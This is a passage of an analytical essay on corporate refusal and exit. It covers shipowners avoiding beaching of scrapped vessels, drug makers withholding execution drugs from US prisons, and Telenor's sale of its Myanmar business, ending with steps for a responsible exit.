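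In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal also let the claim continue. Lord Justice Coulson said the company "could, and should, have insisted on the sale to a so-called 'green' yard", as quoted in *Bangladesh Shipbreaking* (2021) by Leigh Day, the widow's lawyers.

The court decided only that the claim was arguable. Begum also faced a one-year time limit, which CMS thought might defeat the claim (*The law of tort does not stand still*). TradeWinds later reported that the case would not go to trial, so the courts never decided whether Maran (UK) was liable.

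The ruling still makes it risky for a seller to claim it did not know where the ship was going. A seller can often work out the likely destination from the price. At September 2026 prices, a bid of $500 per LDT for scrapping a tanker makes sense for a yard in Bangladesh but not for one in Turkey.

Norwegian prosecutors did get a penalty against one seller, the shipping company Altera Infrastructure. The company, then called Teekay Offshore, had used two shuttle tankers, the Navion Britannia and the Alexita Spirit, in the North Sea for almost twenty years. Oil companies do not accept such tankers once they are over 20 years old, so the ships' contracts were not renewed. The ships left for Asia shortly before they turned 20, and Altera sold them for scrapping while they were laid up in Sri Lanka. The buyer was again Wirana, and both ships ended up on the beach at Alang.

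Økokrim, Norway's economic and environmental crime authority, fined Altera NOK 8 million (about €700,000) in June 2024, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Norwegian Altera Infrastructure fined for beaching two ships in India*. Økokrim's *Norwegian company fined for beaching two ships* says that Altera knew the rules and chose India partly for profit. Altera first refused to pay, then accepted the fine before a four-week trial was due to begin. It did not admit guilt, but the fine has the legal effect of a sentence.

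The case shows that selling a ship far from home doesn't always protect the seller, but the fine was only about €350,000 per ship. If beaching earned an owner an extra €2 million and one owner in ten was caught, the fine would have to be €20 million to cancel the expected gain.

### How to keep a ship off the beach

**Selling directly to an approved yard** gives the owner the most control, because it can inspect the yard, sign the contract and follow the work. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers tells members in its guidelines to avoid both beaching and cash buyers. Petrobras, SBM and Shell already do so, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform. The owner gives up the higher South Asian price, around $2 million for a ship like the Visakha.

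Shipowners say approved yards lack capacity, while campaigners say yards inside the EU use only 5% of theirs. Size explains part of the disagreement. In the campaigners' figures, EU yards took 22% of the EU-linked ships but only 5% of the tonnage. That is about 2,200 light displacement tonnes (LDT) per ship, compared with an average of about 12,800 for the beached ships. Spare capacity at a yard for small ships doesn't help the owner of a large tanker, although yards in Turkey take many larger ships.

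Owners can follow this policy on paper by choosing a yard with a weak certificate. BIMCO's alliance is looking for ways to stop unrecognised bodies from issuing certificates. Owners can also avoid the policy by selling a ship a year or two before they would have scrapped it.

The seller can add a resale clause to the contract that requires a cash buyer to use a particular yard or one that meets a named standard. But if the buyer is a shell company, it can ignore the clause and shut down before anyone sues. A more reliable method is to hold a deposit from the buyer in escrow until the right yard confirms delivery. For the Visakha, the deposit would need to be at least $2 million, or the buyer could forfeit it and still make money by sending the ship to Pakistan.

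A scrapping policy that applies only to ships sold as scrap is easy to avoid by selling old ships for further trading. An owner can extend the policy to every ship it sells above a certain age, say 15 years, and require the buyer to accept the same recycling terms and pass them on to the next buyer. Each resale makes the terms harder to enforce, and an owner can still sell a ship just before it reaches the age limit.

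Some buyers of old ships intend to use them. More than 1,000 dry bulk carriers over 25 years old are still in service, according to MarineLink's *Ship Breaking* (2026). Price can therefore be a better sign than age that a buyer plans to scrap the ship. If the buyer pays little more than scrap value when freight rates are high, the seller should ask why the buyer expects to earn so little from the ship.

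**A bank can make approved recycling a condition of a ship loan**, whatever flag the ship flies. The condition normally ends when the owner repays the loan, possibly years before the ship is retired. The bank can partly solve this by applying the condition to the borrower's whole fleet for as long as it lends to the company. The owner can still move to a less demanding lender, or sell the ship to a company that has no loan.

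**Charging for a recycling licence** would remove the reward for beaching, which none of the other options does. A study for the Commission by the consultancy Ecorys, the ship-certification company DNV-GL and Erasmus University proposed the licence. Under the scheme described in Ships & Ports' *European Commission report recommends ship recycling license*, money would build up over a ship's working life in an account that stayed with the ship when it changed owners. The last owner would get the money back only after recycling the ship at an EU-approved yard. In its 2025 review, the Commission kept the idea as an option for all ships that call at EU ports, whatever their flag, but it has not proposed a law.

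The licence, like a clean-up bond on an oil well, works only if the sum is large enough. Suppose the deposit for a 10,000 LDT tanker had reached $1.5 million by December 2025, matching the gap between Bangladeshi and Turkish scrap prices for the ship at the time. By September 2026 the gap had grown to about $2.2 million, so the owner could have forfeited the deposit, beached the ship and still come out about $700,000 ahead. The required sum would need to follow scrap prices or include a generous margin.

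Ships that never visit EU ports would not pay. An owner could also move an ageing ship to routes within Asia to avoid further payments. But the money already in the account would stay there, so beaching the ship would still cost the owner something.

The Commission's other option is to make a ship's *beneficial owner* responsible, whatever flag the ship flies. The beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately controls the ship and profits from it. This rule would cover many EU-owned ships that have never had an EU flag. But owners can hide behind layers of companies, and the rule would stop applying after a genuine sale to an owner outside the EU. The licence would still apply after such a sale, as long as the ship kept calling at EU ports.

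## Refusing to supply a product: execution drugs

Smokers could still buy cigarettes at petrol stations after CVS stopped selling them, but US prisons have far fewer places to buy drugs for executions. Manufacturers began refusing to supply them in 2011, and by 2016 no company with a suitable drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would knowingly sell it for this purpose. States kept executing prisoners by using other suppliers, drugs and methods. Executions fell for several years, then almost doubled in 2025.

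### How the manufacturers withdrew

Until 2010 most states that used lethal injection gave the same three drugs, in a sequence that Oklahoma's chief medical examiner had devised in 1977. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, a second drug paralysed the body, and potassium chloride stopped the heart. If the first drug failed, the prisoner could be in agony without being able to move or speak.

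Hospira was the only US company that made sodium thiopental. It suspended production in 2009 because its supplier had stopped making the active ingredient, and it planned to restart at a plant near Milan. Italy then demanded an assurance that no prison would use the drug in an execution. Hospira could not control what buyers did with the drug, so it gave up making it on 21 January 2011. Sodium thiopental made up less than 0.25% of Hospira's sales, according to Marris's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*.

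Patients also lost access to sodium thiopental. Anaesthetists still considered it a first choice in many cases, including for some elderly and obstetric patients, according to AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*.

Oklahoma had already switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that only the Danish company Lundbeck sold in the United States, as Nembutal. In January 2011 a Lundbeck spokeswoman told Marris that the company objected to the drug's use in executions but legally "can't control that". By July it had devised a distribution system that denied the drug to prisons in states with lethal injection, according to PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* (2011). Lundbeck says the system took five months to set up. Unlike Hospira, the company kept its drug available to people with severe seizures.

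Lundbeck later passed Nembutal to Akorn under a contract that required Akorn to keep the ban on sales for executions, according to The Verge's *Killshot* (2013).

Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and announced controls on seven drugs in May 2016. Hospira had already prohibited the use of its products in executions, so the announcement had "limited immediate impact", according to WHYY's *Pfizer says it’s blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*. But with Pfizer's ban, every manufacturer of an FDA-approved drug suitable for executions now prohibited that use. Baxter, AuroMedics and AbbVie added their own objections in 2017, according to the company statements listed in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection*.

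### How distribution controls work

A drug manufacturer usually sells to wholesalers, which can resell to any licensed buyer, including a prison. A company that wants to keep a drug on the market but out of execution chambers also has to control resale.

- **It limits who can sell the drug.** Lundbeck began selling directly to hospitals, with a division of the distributor Cardinal Health reviewing every order and shipping it. Pfizer sells its seven drugs only through selected wholesalers and distributors and to some direct buyers.
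- **It makes buyers sign.** Hospitals that ordered Nembutal had to promise not to use it for capital punishment or resell it, and Lundbeck could cut off any that broke the promise, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. Pfizer (2016) bars its distributors from reselling to prisons for executions. Government buyers must certify that they will use the drugs only for patients, and BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs* adds that they may not pass them to anyone else.
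- **It traces what it has sold.** One manufacturer quoted in Reprieve's *Exposing the myth of the “humane execution* supports giving packs unique serial numbers. If a pack turns up in a prison, the company can then find out which buyer let it go.
- **It tries to get diverted drugs back.** This has often failed. In 2017 the distributor McKesson said that Arkansas had bought a Pfizer drug without disclosing what it was for. McKesson refunded the money and asked for the drug back, but Arkansas kept it. The manufacturer Alvogen went to court in Nevada in 2018, and a judge blocked the state from using its drug hours before an execution.

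These controls do not affect drugs a state already has. Texas used pentobarbital past its expiry date in September 2013. Labels on Arkansas's potassium chloride suggested as late as 2015 that Hospira had made it, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Buyers also make mistakes. In 2014 a Louisiana hospital sent prison officials 20 vials of a painkiller without realising it was for an execution.

### Illegal imports

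When sodium thiopental ran short in 2010, several states bought it from Dream Pharma, a British wholesaler that rented space at the back of a London driving school. The FDA let the shipments through without checking their safety, effectiveness or quality. Britain banned exports of the drug in November 2010, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration seized Georgia's supply the following year.

The Intercept's *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* links the same batch to one execution in Arizona and two in Georgia. All three men died with their eyes open, and the drug had almost certainly expired. A lawyer for the man in Arizona concluded that his client had been conscious but paralysed when the third drug stopped his heart.

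Later, a salesman in India with no pharmaceutical background sold drugs to at least four states in breach of federal law.

### Compounding pharmacies

A *compounding pharmacy* mixes or alters drugs, traditionally for one patient with a prescription. It might remove an ingredient that causes an allergy or turn a pill into a liquid. State boards license these pharmacies, but the FDA doesn't approve their products, so a compounded drug hasn't gone through the tests that a manufacturer's version has. A 2013 law brought large compounders under FDA supervision if they chose to register, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Compounding Pharmacies*. Congress passed it after contaminated injections from a Massachusetts compounder caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people.

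South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in an execution in October 2012, and Texas, Georgia and other states also turned to compounders. Compounded pentobarbital loses its strength faster than the manufactured drug, so a state has to keep finding someone willing to make more.

In 2018 a BuzzFeed News reporter found that Texas had bought execution drugs from Greenpark Compounding Pharmacy in Houston. The state's pharmacy board had cited Greenpark for 48 violations in eight years, including out-of-date drugs and poor procedures for preparing injections. It had also put the pharmacy's licence on probation after a faulty prescription sent a child to hospital. The purchase shows how little a state may demand of a supplier when few are willing to sell, though Greenpark's record doesn't prove that the drugs Texas bought were faulty.

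Indiana had a similar problem in November 2026. It paid $275,000 for six vials of pentobarbital to execute Jeffrey Weisheit. His lawyers said that a hospital would have paid $9,000. From an invoice that the state had not fully blacked out, they identified the seller as Pharmaneek, a pharmacy facing suspension of its licence over alleged safety violations. Indiana has not confirmed the name (Rahman, 2026, *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*).

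A buyer willing to pay thirty times the usual price barely responds to price. The earlier supply-and-demand formula therefore gives leakage close to 100%, as long as someone is willing to sell.

### Midazolam and a new federal supplier

Other states switched to midazolam, a sedative that doctors use before operations, which was easier to get than thiopental or pentobarbital. But it does not reliably keep a person unconscious through severe pain. In 2014 an Ohio prisoner gasped and writhed after receiving it, and an execution in Arizona took almost two hours.

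The best-known failure that year was the execution of Clayton Lockett in Oklahoma. He began to writhe and tried to lift his head after the injection. Staff had punctured him 16 times looking for a vein, and the vein they used collapsed, so the drugs collected under his skin. The drug mixture, which included midazolam, was untested, but a better drug might have failed too.

States changed their execution procedures so often that executions in the same state sometimes followed different procedures, according to law professor Deborah Denno's study of more than 300 court cases (Denno 2014).

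The federal government solved its supply problem by finding a company outside the ordinary medicines market. Absolute Standards, a small Connecticut firm that mainly makes chemicals for calibrating laboratory equipment, had no reputation among doctors or patients to protect. It produced the pentobarbital for the 13 federal executions between July 2020 and January 2021, which were almost half of all US executions in 2020 and 2021. In 2024, after its name became public, it told Connecticut legislators that it had stopped making the drug in December 2020.

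The Biden administration withdrew the federal pentobarbital procedure after a review warned that it might cause unnecessary suffering. The Justice Department authorised it again in 2026, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026).

### Nitrogen and firing squads

Some states stopped depending on drugs. In January 2024 Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas, which kills by displacing oxygen. Louisiana used the same method in March 2025 for its first execution in 15 years, and witnesses said the prisoner shook and jerked. An Alabama nitrogen execution in October 2025 lasted nearly 40 minutes.

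South Carolina introduced the firing squad. An autopsy after one execution in April 2025 showed that the shooters had missed the prisoner's heart, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025).

Drug makers were only partly responsible for Alabama's change. The state still had drugs for lethal injection, but in 2022 its staff repeatedly struggled to find a vein. One execution that year took more than three hours.

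### Laws that hide the supplier

Texas once released the names of its execution drug suppliers on request. In 2013 a disclosure identified Woodlands Compounding Pharmacy, whose owner complained of hate mail and asked for the drugs back. Texas refused, and in 2015 it made suppliers' names secret.

In 2013, Georgia made the identity of anyone who supplies execution drugs a "confidential state secret." More than a dozen states now hide the names of people involved in lethal injections, according to *This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections* (Blau, 2026).

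States argue that secrecy protects suppliers from violence and harassment. A Texas lawyer told an appeals court that anonymity was pharmacies' only protection. But The Intercept reports that Texas's evidence of physical danger consisted mainly of a strongly worded letter and a blog post with a picture of an exploding head. The stronger reason for secrecy is probably commercial. Virginia's governor said in 2016 that manufacturers would not do business with the state if it had to name them.

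Secrecy also makes distribution controls harder to enforce, because a manufacturer can't cut off a wholesaler it can't identify. It means prisoners have to show that a drug may cause them severe pain without knowing who made it. In November 2026, Tennessee was still asking a judge to keep its supplier's name secret, according to TMZ's *Christa Pike* (2026).

### Whether executions fell

The table gives the number of executions in the United States each year. The peak was 98, in 1999.

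| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | At least 31 by 19 November |

The 2025 figure is one lower than the 48 in the Death Penalty Information Center's December report because that total includes an execution in Georgia that did not go ahead. The 2026 minimum adds later executions in Florida and Indiana to the 23 up to 18 August given in the Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026).

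Shortages held up some executions. Kentucky's governor delayed several in 2010. In 2014 an Oklahoma court postponed two because the state could not find the drugs, according to The Week's *Oklahoma postponed two executions because it ran out of lethal injection drugs*. In 2016 Ohio had set execution dates for more than two dozen prisoners but had no drugs to carry them out. South Carolina carried out no executions for 13 years, then resumed in 2024 after a new secrecy law helped it buy pentobarbital.

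The national effect is much harder to estimate, because executions had already been falling by about 6% a year between 1999 and 2009, before Hospira left. If that had continued, there would have been about 33 in 2016 instead of 20, so the shortage might account for up to 13 fewer executions that year. But 2009 had unusually many executions, because states were catching up after a Supreme Court case had delayed them in 2007 and 2008. If the decline is measured from 1999 to the 2007–2009 average instead, the trend predicts about 21 executions in 2016, close to the actual 20.

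No published study seems to have separated the effect of the shortage from the effects of the other causes. A study could try to do this by comparing states that ran out of drugs with states that still had stock, looking only at prisoners who had exhausted their appeals.

**Fewer death sentences** are part of the longer decline. Juries imposed 315 in 1996 and fewer than 50 in 2015, according to *Abolition in Waiting*. But prisoners often wait two decades for execution, and about 2,900 people were on death row in 2016, so states had not run out of prisoners to execute. The drop in sentences may matter more as evidence that prosecutors and juries were losing enthusiasm for the penalty.

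Courts stopped executions for reasons unrelated to drug supply. Florida's were on hold in early 2016 because the Supreme Court had struck down the way the state's judges imposed death sentences. Litigation had kept California's executions on hold for five years when Hospira withdrew (Los Angeles Times, 2011), though the state is often listed among those without drugs. Court rulings can also increase executions. The Marshall Project's *A Long Decline in Executions Takes a Detour* (2017) attributes that year's small rise to court rulings as well as intermittent access to drugs.

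Governors largely explain the jump in executions in 2025. Florida, where the governor sets execution dates, went from one execution in 2024 to 19 in 2025, accounting for 18 of the 22 additional executions nationwide. A state that could increase executions this much in a year was not short of drugs. The Supreme Court also made executions easier to carry out by refusing every request to delay one in 2025, and *Executions are Up but the Sky is Not Falling* (2025), an opinion article, identifies the Court as the main driver of the rise. However, the Court's approach applied in every state, while most of the increase happened in one. Florida carried out its 20th execution of 2026 on 19 November, a state record, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026).

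I think the refusals had a large effect in states that were already hesitant about executions, such as Ohio, but little lasting effect in the states most determined to carry them out. Texas alone carried out 73 executions between 2016 and August 2026 (Lotz 2026, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*).

### Whether executions became worse

Lethal injection was already unreliable when manufacturers supplied the drugs. Reprieve, a London-based group that campaigns against the death penalty, counted 73 botched executions among 1,407 lethal injections up to December 2023, about 5% (*Lethal injection in the modern era*, 2024). They occurred whether the main drug was thiopental, pentobarbital or midazolam. Reprieve thinks the true number is much higher, because many states hide parts of the procedure from witnesses.

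An overall rate can hide a change over time. Verdict's *The Dreadful Failure of Lethal Injection* (2021) reports that mishaps increased substantially between 2010 and 2020, as states tried at least ten drug combinations. In 2022 more than a third of execution attempts went wrong. But journalists and lawyers were also watching executions more closely by then, and many of the 2022 failures involved problems with veins rather than with the drugs.

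Delay itself probably causes some of the harm. Reprieve found that the odds of a botched execution rise by 6% with each year of a prisoner's age. If a shortage delays an execution by ten years, the odds rise by about 80%, which would increase a 5% risk to nearly 9%.

A shortage can also lead states to rush executions. In 2017, Arkansas planned an unprecedented seven executions in 11 days because its drugs were about to expire (Lain, 2026, *Lethal Injection Then and Now*).

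The cause of a failed execution can be hard to establish. On 30 September 2026, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee, apparently becoming the first person in the United States to survive even one dose of execution drugs. Her lawyers said her arms were swollen and blistered, which may mean that some of the drug never reached her bloodstream. The governor ordered an outside review. *Why Tennessee's Botched Death Row Execution Could Happen Anywhere* (Blakinger, 2026) identifies prisoners' age and illnesses, the competence of execution teams, and secrecy as recurring problems. Major medical organisations oppose taking part in executions, so states are short of skilled staff as well as drugs.

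### Who is responsible for the worse methods

State officials say that prisoners suffered from substitute drugs because activists pressed companies to withhold one that worked. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar complaint in 2015, when the Supreme Court heard *Glossip v. Gross*, a challenge to Oklahoma's use of midazolam. He described the campaign as a "guerrilla war" against the death penalty and argued that opponents had cut off the better drugs, then asked courts to forbid the rest. The Court allowed midazolam by five votes to four, and Alito wrote the opinion.

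Some opponents of the death penalty accept part of the causal claim. In *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, Boynton (2025) attributes the trend towards crueller methods partly to abolitionists' success. Maya Foa of Reprieve had worked with about two dozen drug companies on their restrictions. When Pfizer announced its ban, she said that reliance on compounders could lead to more botched executions.

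According to The Marshall Project, Denno replied that Alito had exaggerated the activists' influence and overlooked a sceptical public and a medical community appalled by its unwitting role. The companies also had their own reasons. Hospira feared legal liability in Italy, and doctors had criticised Lundbeck in an open letter in *The Lancet*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Glossip*, argued that a shortage of better drugs cannot make a cruel method constitutional. A state that cannot get a suitable drug can choose not to execute the prisoner.

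Drug makers can reasonably say that they sell medicines to treat patients and never agreed to supply executioners. Abolitionists add that the drug shortage delayed executions, led to official pauses and made the death penalty more expensive. Lain argues that the resulting scandals brought executions back to public attention, although lethal injection was supposed to make them easy to ignore. Blau found that Georgia had spent more than $1.1 million on at least one contractor since the start of the pandemic, during which it carried out one execution. Some of that money pays for medical staff, so the drug makers' refusal did not cause all of the spending.

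Much of the disagreement about the refusals is over what counts as the harm, and it can persist even when both sides agree on the facts about the drugs. Suppose the refusals reduced executions in 2016 from 33 to 20. If only the prisoners' pain matters, the refusals did good overall unless pain per execution rose by more than 65%. If there would have been 21 executions without the refusals, a rise of just 5% cancels the benefit. An abolitionist sees the death itself as the main harm, so a more painful method offsets little of the benefit of fewer executions.

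### What makes a refusal hold

A refusal lasts longer when it also binds the next supplier. When Lundbeck sold the product to Akorn, it wrote its ban on sales to prisons into the contract, so the sale did not reopen the supply to prisons. A company that sells a product line can do the same and require its buyer to pass the condition on to later buyers.

The refusing company should also consider who outside its own industry could supply the product. Controls at every major drug company did not stop a laboratory-chemicals firm from supplying the federal government. Well-known companies have the most to lose from supplying execution drugs, so the remaining suppliers tend to have little reputation at risk or to be protected by secrecy laws. A government looking for a replacement AI supplier could also offer more money and confidentiality, although an advanced model may be much harder to make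 than pentobarbital.

Suppliers have more influence when the buyer needs their other products. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, said in 2019 that he feared drug companies would stop selling medicines to the state for its other programmes if it diverted some to executions. Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018. But a threat like this can endanger patients, and a company should be reluctant to carry it out.

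Restricting a harmful use can preserve legitimate access that would be lost if the company withdrew the product. Hospira's exit took thiopental away from surgical patients, while Lundbeck's controls kept pentobarbital available to hospitals. Restrictions take more work, because someone has to check orders and investigate leaks for as long as the product is on sale. The company also needs to start before the buyer builds up a stockpile, and to find out how long that stock will last.

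Before refusing, a company can ask what the buyer would do if every known supplier refused. For states seeking execution drugs, the options included giving up, waiting, buying from a poorly regulated pharmacy, and using a gas that no state had tried. Ohio and Alabama chose very differently, so a single national estimate of leakage would have poorly predicted what either state did.

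## Leaving a country or a business partner responsibly

*Responsible disengagement* means ending a business relationship in a way that identifies and limits the harm that ending it may cause. A firm may be right to leave a country under military rule and still endanger its former customers or staff by how it leaves. The main standards agree that firms should consider this harm before they disengage, but they differ in how much they require.

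### What the standards require

Under the commentary on Principle 19 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a firm whose business partner is abusing people's rights should first use its *leverage*, meaning its ability to change what the partner does. If it has too little leverage, it should try to get more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account a credible assessment of the harm that leaving might do. Some partners are hard to replace, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner the firm needs to see improvement. A firm that stays should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and must accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

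The OECD's revised guidelines for multinational companies (2023) also treat leaving as a last resort, after trying to fix the problem or suspending the relationship. The revision made the advice on leaving more specific. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the advice includes consulting the people affected and addressing the harm that leaving could cause.

Neither standard is legally binding. Governments that back the OECD guidelines must each set up a *National Contact Point*, which handles complaints against companies but cannot order compensation.

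The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive was going to turn part of this into law. In its original 2024 form, a company had to end a relationship as a last resort if it could not stop serious abuse. An amending directive removed that duty, as Clifford Chance (2026) confirms, and came into force on 18 March 2026, according to Exten-Wright (2026), in *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026), a campaign group's legal analysis, describes what is left:

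- Suspending the relationship is still required as a last resort. The company must first consider whether suspension would do more harm than continuing. It must also give reasonable notice and keep the decision under review.
- A company may stay with a partner without risking penalties for that alone, as long as it can reasonably expect its plan for improvement to work.
- It no longer has to consult the people affected before it suspends a relationship.
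- The directive now covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They must comply from July 2029.

Companies will still end contracts, but the directive no longer covers how to do so responsibly, so they will have to rely on the UN and OECD standards. National governments can still set stricter rules on suspension, because the directive does not limit them on that point.

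Much of this guidance is about dropping a supplier. When a firm sells a whole subsidiary, the buyer also takes over the subsidiary's records, equipment and local staff.

### Telenor sells its business in Myanmar

Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, began operating in Myanmar in 2014 and had about 18 million customers there by 2021. On 1 February that year the army overthrew the elected government. In July Telenor agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. The sale closed on 25 March 2022.

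The most detailed public account is the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025) on a complaint that the research group SOMO filed on behalf of 474 Myanmar organisations. It shows that the authorities were already demanding more from Telenor before the coup. They requested stored customer data 70 times in 2019 and 153 times in 2021. Telenor complied with 86% of the requests in 2019 and with all of them after the coup, so the few it refused in 2021 must have come in January.

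One request for customer data can cover many people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Telenor gave the junta data on 1,300 customers after the coup, and that nearly 500 of them risked arrest as a result. The data showed who had called whom and could show where they were, but not what they had said. The National Contact Point did not investigate individual cases, but thought it probable that such data could have helped the junta identify and persecute people.

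Telenor had also bought, installed and tested equipment that would let the authorities listen to calls as they happened. It says it never switched the equipment on.

Telenor considered handing back its licence, shutting down the network or selling the business. It chose a sale because customers, hospitals and banks would keep their service, and because the planned buyer, M1, would be a fourth operator independent of the military. The second reason no longer applied because the junta would insist on a local majority owner, as was publicly known by November 2021. That owner was Shwe Byain Phyu Group, a Myanmar conglomerate with well-known ties to the junta.

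Telenor ran a background check on Shwe Byain Phyu but never spoke to the company, and did not change its plans. That same month, Telenor updated its written human rights assessment, which covered what would happen if Telenor abandoned the business or became insolvent, but not the sale it was about to make.

The new owners received the customer data and the interception equipment. The contract with M1 contained no specific human rights requirements, although M1 had said it hoped to continue Telenor's human rights work.

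### The complaint and the court cases

Mediation between Telenor and the complainants began only in June 2022, after the sale, because Telenor said earlier talks would endanger its staff. The two sides agreed that the duty to assess human rights risks applies to a sale. Telenor paid for a study of digital surveillance in Myanmar, and both sides promised to explore a fund for people at risk. The complainants wanted Telenor to put in $180 million, or $10 per former customer, which was more than the sale price. They wanted the fund to pay for emergency grants and safer ways to communicate, while Telenor thought it should only raise awareness of digital risks. The talks broke down in 2024.

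In December 2025 the National Contact Point found that Telenor's assessment of human rights risks did not meet the OECD guidelines. Telenor had no exit plan before the coup and did not properly reassess the sale when the junta demanded a local owner. It also did not help customers protect themselves from misuse of their data. The National Contact Point recommended that Telenor help pay for the relief fund.

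In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit filed a class action for everyone whose data Telenor had shared. It includes individual claims by the activist Aung Thu and by the widow of Zeya Thaw, a prominent opponent of the junta. According to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*, the lawsuit alleges that soldiers arrested and later executed Zeya Thaw after Telenor handed over his call records. SOMO supports the plaintiffs.

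The claim is for about €9,000 per customer and at least 130 million kroner in total, based on 1,253 phone numbers, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. A district court allowed the class action in September, and Telenor appealed in October. So far the courts have considered only whether the customers can sue as a group.

Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters on 15 September 2026. They suspect the company of complicity in crimes against humanity and of breaking sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Norway's News in English's *Authorities raid Telenor offices* (2026) reports that the police have charged the company but no individuals. Separately, a customer has complained to the body that monitors Norway's compliance with European rules that Norwegian authorities failed to protect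 his data during the sale, according to Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026).

### How strong Telenor's defence is

Telenor argues that it could not stay without breaking sanctions or endangering its staff. The junta wanted it to switch on the interception equipment, which needed software updates that EU and Norwegian sanctions prohibited. This is a good reason to leave, but a weaker reason to leave the equipment behind. Police are investigating whether Telenor needed permission from the Norwegian foreign ministry to transfer the equipment to the buyers.

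The danger to staff is the stronger part of the defence. Telenor says its employees risked prison, torture or death if they disobeyed the junta. The data centre was in an area under martial law, and the company believed soldiers would probably discover any attempt to delete the records before it was finished. In its reply to the findings, Telenor (2025) maintains that no employer can order its staff to take such risks.

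The National Contact Point accepted that the danger was serious, but not that it justified putting employees first in every decision. It acknowledged that it had not seen Telenor's confidential risk assessments, which might have changed some of its conclusions. A police lawyer said the threshold for justifying the handover of customer records was "very high" in a case this serious.

The defence is stronger for some decisions than for others. Refusing an order or deleting records could have led to an employee's death. Adding conditions to the contract with M1 would not have required anyone in Myanmar to defy the army, though it might have delayed the sale or deterred the buyer. Warning customers was riskier after the coup, because the junta had banned Telenor from publicising the demands it received. Telenor could have given customers more warning earlier, when it already faced growing pressure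 to hand over data.

Telenor also points out that international standards did not formally include planning an exit before entering a country until 2022 or 2023. That reasonably answers the charge that it broke a rule, but the risk was foreseeable. The army had kept much of its power during the reforms, and a consultancy had warned Telenor in January 2021 that official demands were becoming more severe.

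It is harder to say whether the sale made surveillance worse than if Telenor had stayed. Telenor was already meeting every request for stored data, so the new owners could hardly have complied more often. The sale may have had more effect on interception. According to the study that Telenor funded, people should assume interception was active on all four of Myanmar's mobile networks by 2024. But Telenor has acknowledged that it would probably have switched the equipment on if the junta had threatened its staff, so the sale may have removed a protection that would not have lasted much longer.

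### The steps of a responsible exit

The steps below combine the standards with the lessons from Telenor. Nobody seems to have counted how often firms skip each step, so the omissions noted here come from the cases in this and earlier sections.

1. **Use leverage first.** The firm should ask for a specific change by a specific date and say what it will do if nothing happens. Firms often skip working with other buyers. *UNGPs Appropriate action and the use of leverage* notes that even H&M or Primark may buy only 5% of a factory's output. Ten customers of that size would have far more influence together.

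2. **Ask the people affected.** Telenor counted at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in Myanmar in 2021, but the National Contact Point found no evidence that it had consulted the people most at risk. Firms tend to talk to experts and diplomats instead. Confidential conversations are often still possible in a crisis if the firm already has contacts it can trust.

3. **Assess what the departure will do.** The assessment should compare every realistic option, including staying, and list the likely harm to customers, staff, suppliers and neighbours separately. The part firms miss is repeating it when the deal changes. Telenor had about four months between learning that the junta wanted a local owner and completing the sale.

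4. **Choose and vet the successor.** The firm should find out who will control the business after the sale, who is lending the money and what the government expects from the new owner. It is easy to check only the company that signs the contract. A seller can reserve the right to cancel if a new controlling owner appears before completion, though it then needs another way to leave.

5. **Remove what is dangerous before the handover.** This means deleting data that the successor does not need, disabling or removing equipment that it could misuse, and disposing of hazardous waste. Firms usually leave this until a buyer is waiting. By then it may be illegal or unsafe, as Telenor found. Routine deletion is safer because it starts before a crisis. A company that keeps call records for six months has a tenth as many to hand over as one that keeps them for five years, if it has the same traffic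 throughout.

6. **Write lasting duties into the contract.** Telenor accepted a general statement of good intentions. The National Contact Point said it should at least have required specific human rights policies and procedures. Even firms that do this may forget to bind later buyers, a problem that shipowners face when they resell an old ship.

7. **Fund remedies.** The firm should set money aside for people its operations or departure may harm, in addition to any clean-up guarantee. Firms rarely do this before they receive the sale price. Once they have left, they have less reason to agree on an amount, and the people harmed may have to spend years in court.

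8. **Monitor and report.** The seller should check what happens after the handover and publish the results for a fixed period. This is probably the step that firms skip most. Shell, for instance, does not monitor the oil fields it has sold.

Planning for an exit should start when a firm enters a country. UN guidance from 2023, which the National Contact Point quotes, recommends making arrangements at that stage, such as compensation packages for employees. The firm can then act quickly if it has to leave. If it has only days to do so, protecting people and securing dangerous data should come before getting a good price.

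### Carrying emissions targets over to the buyer

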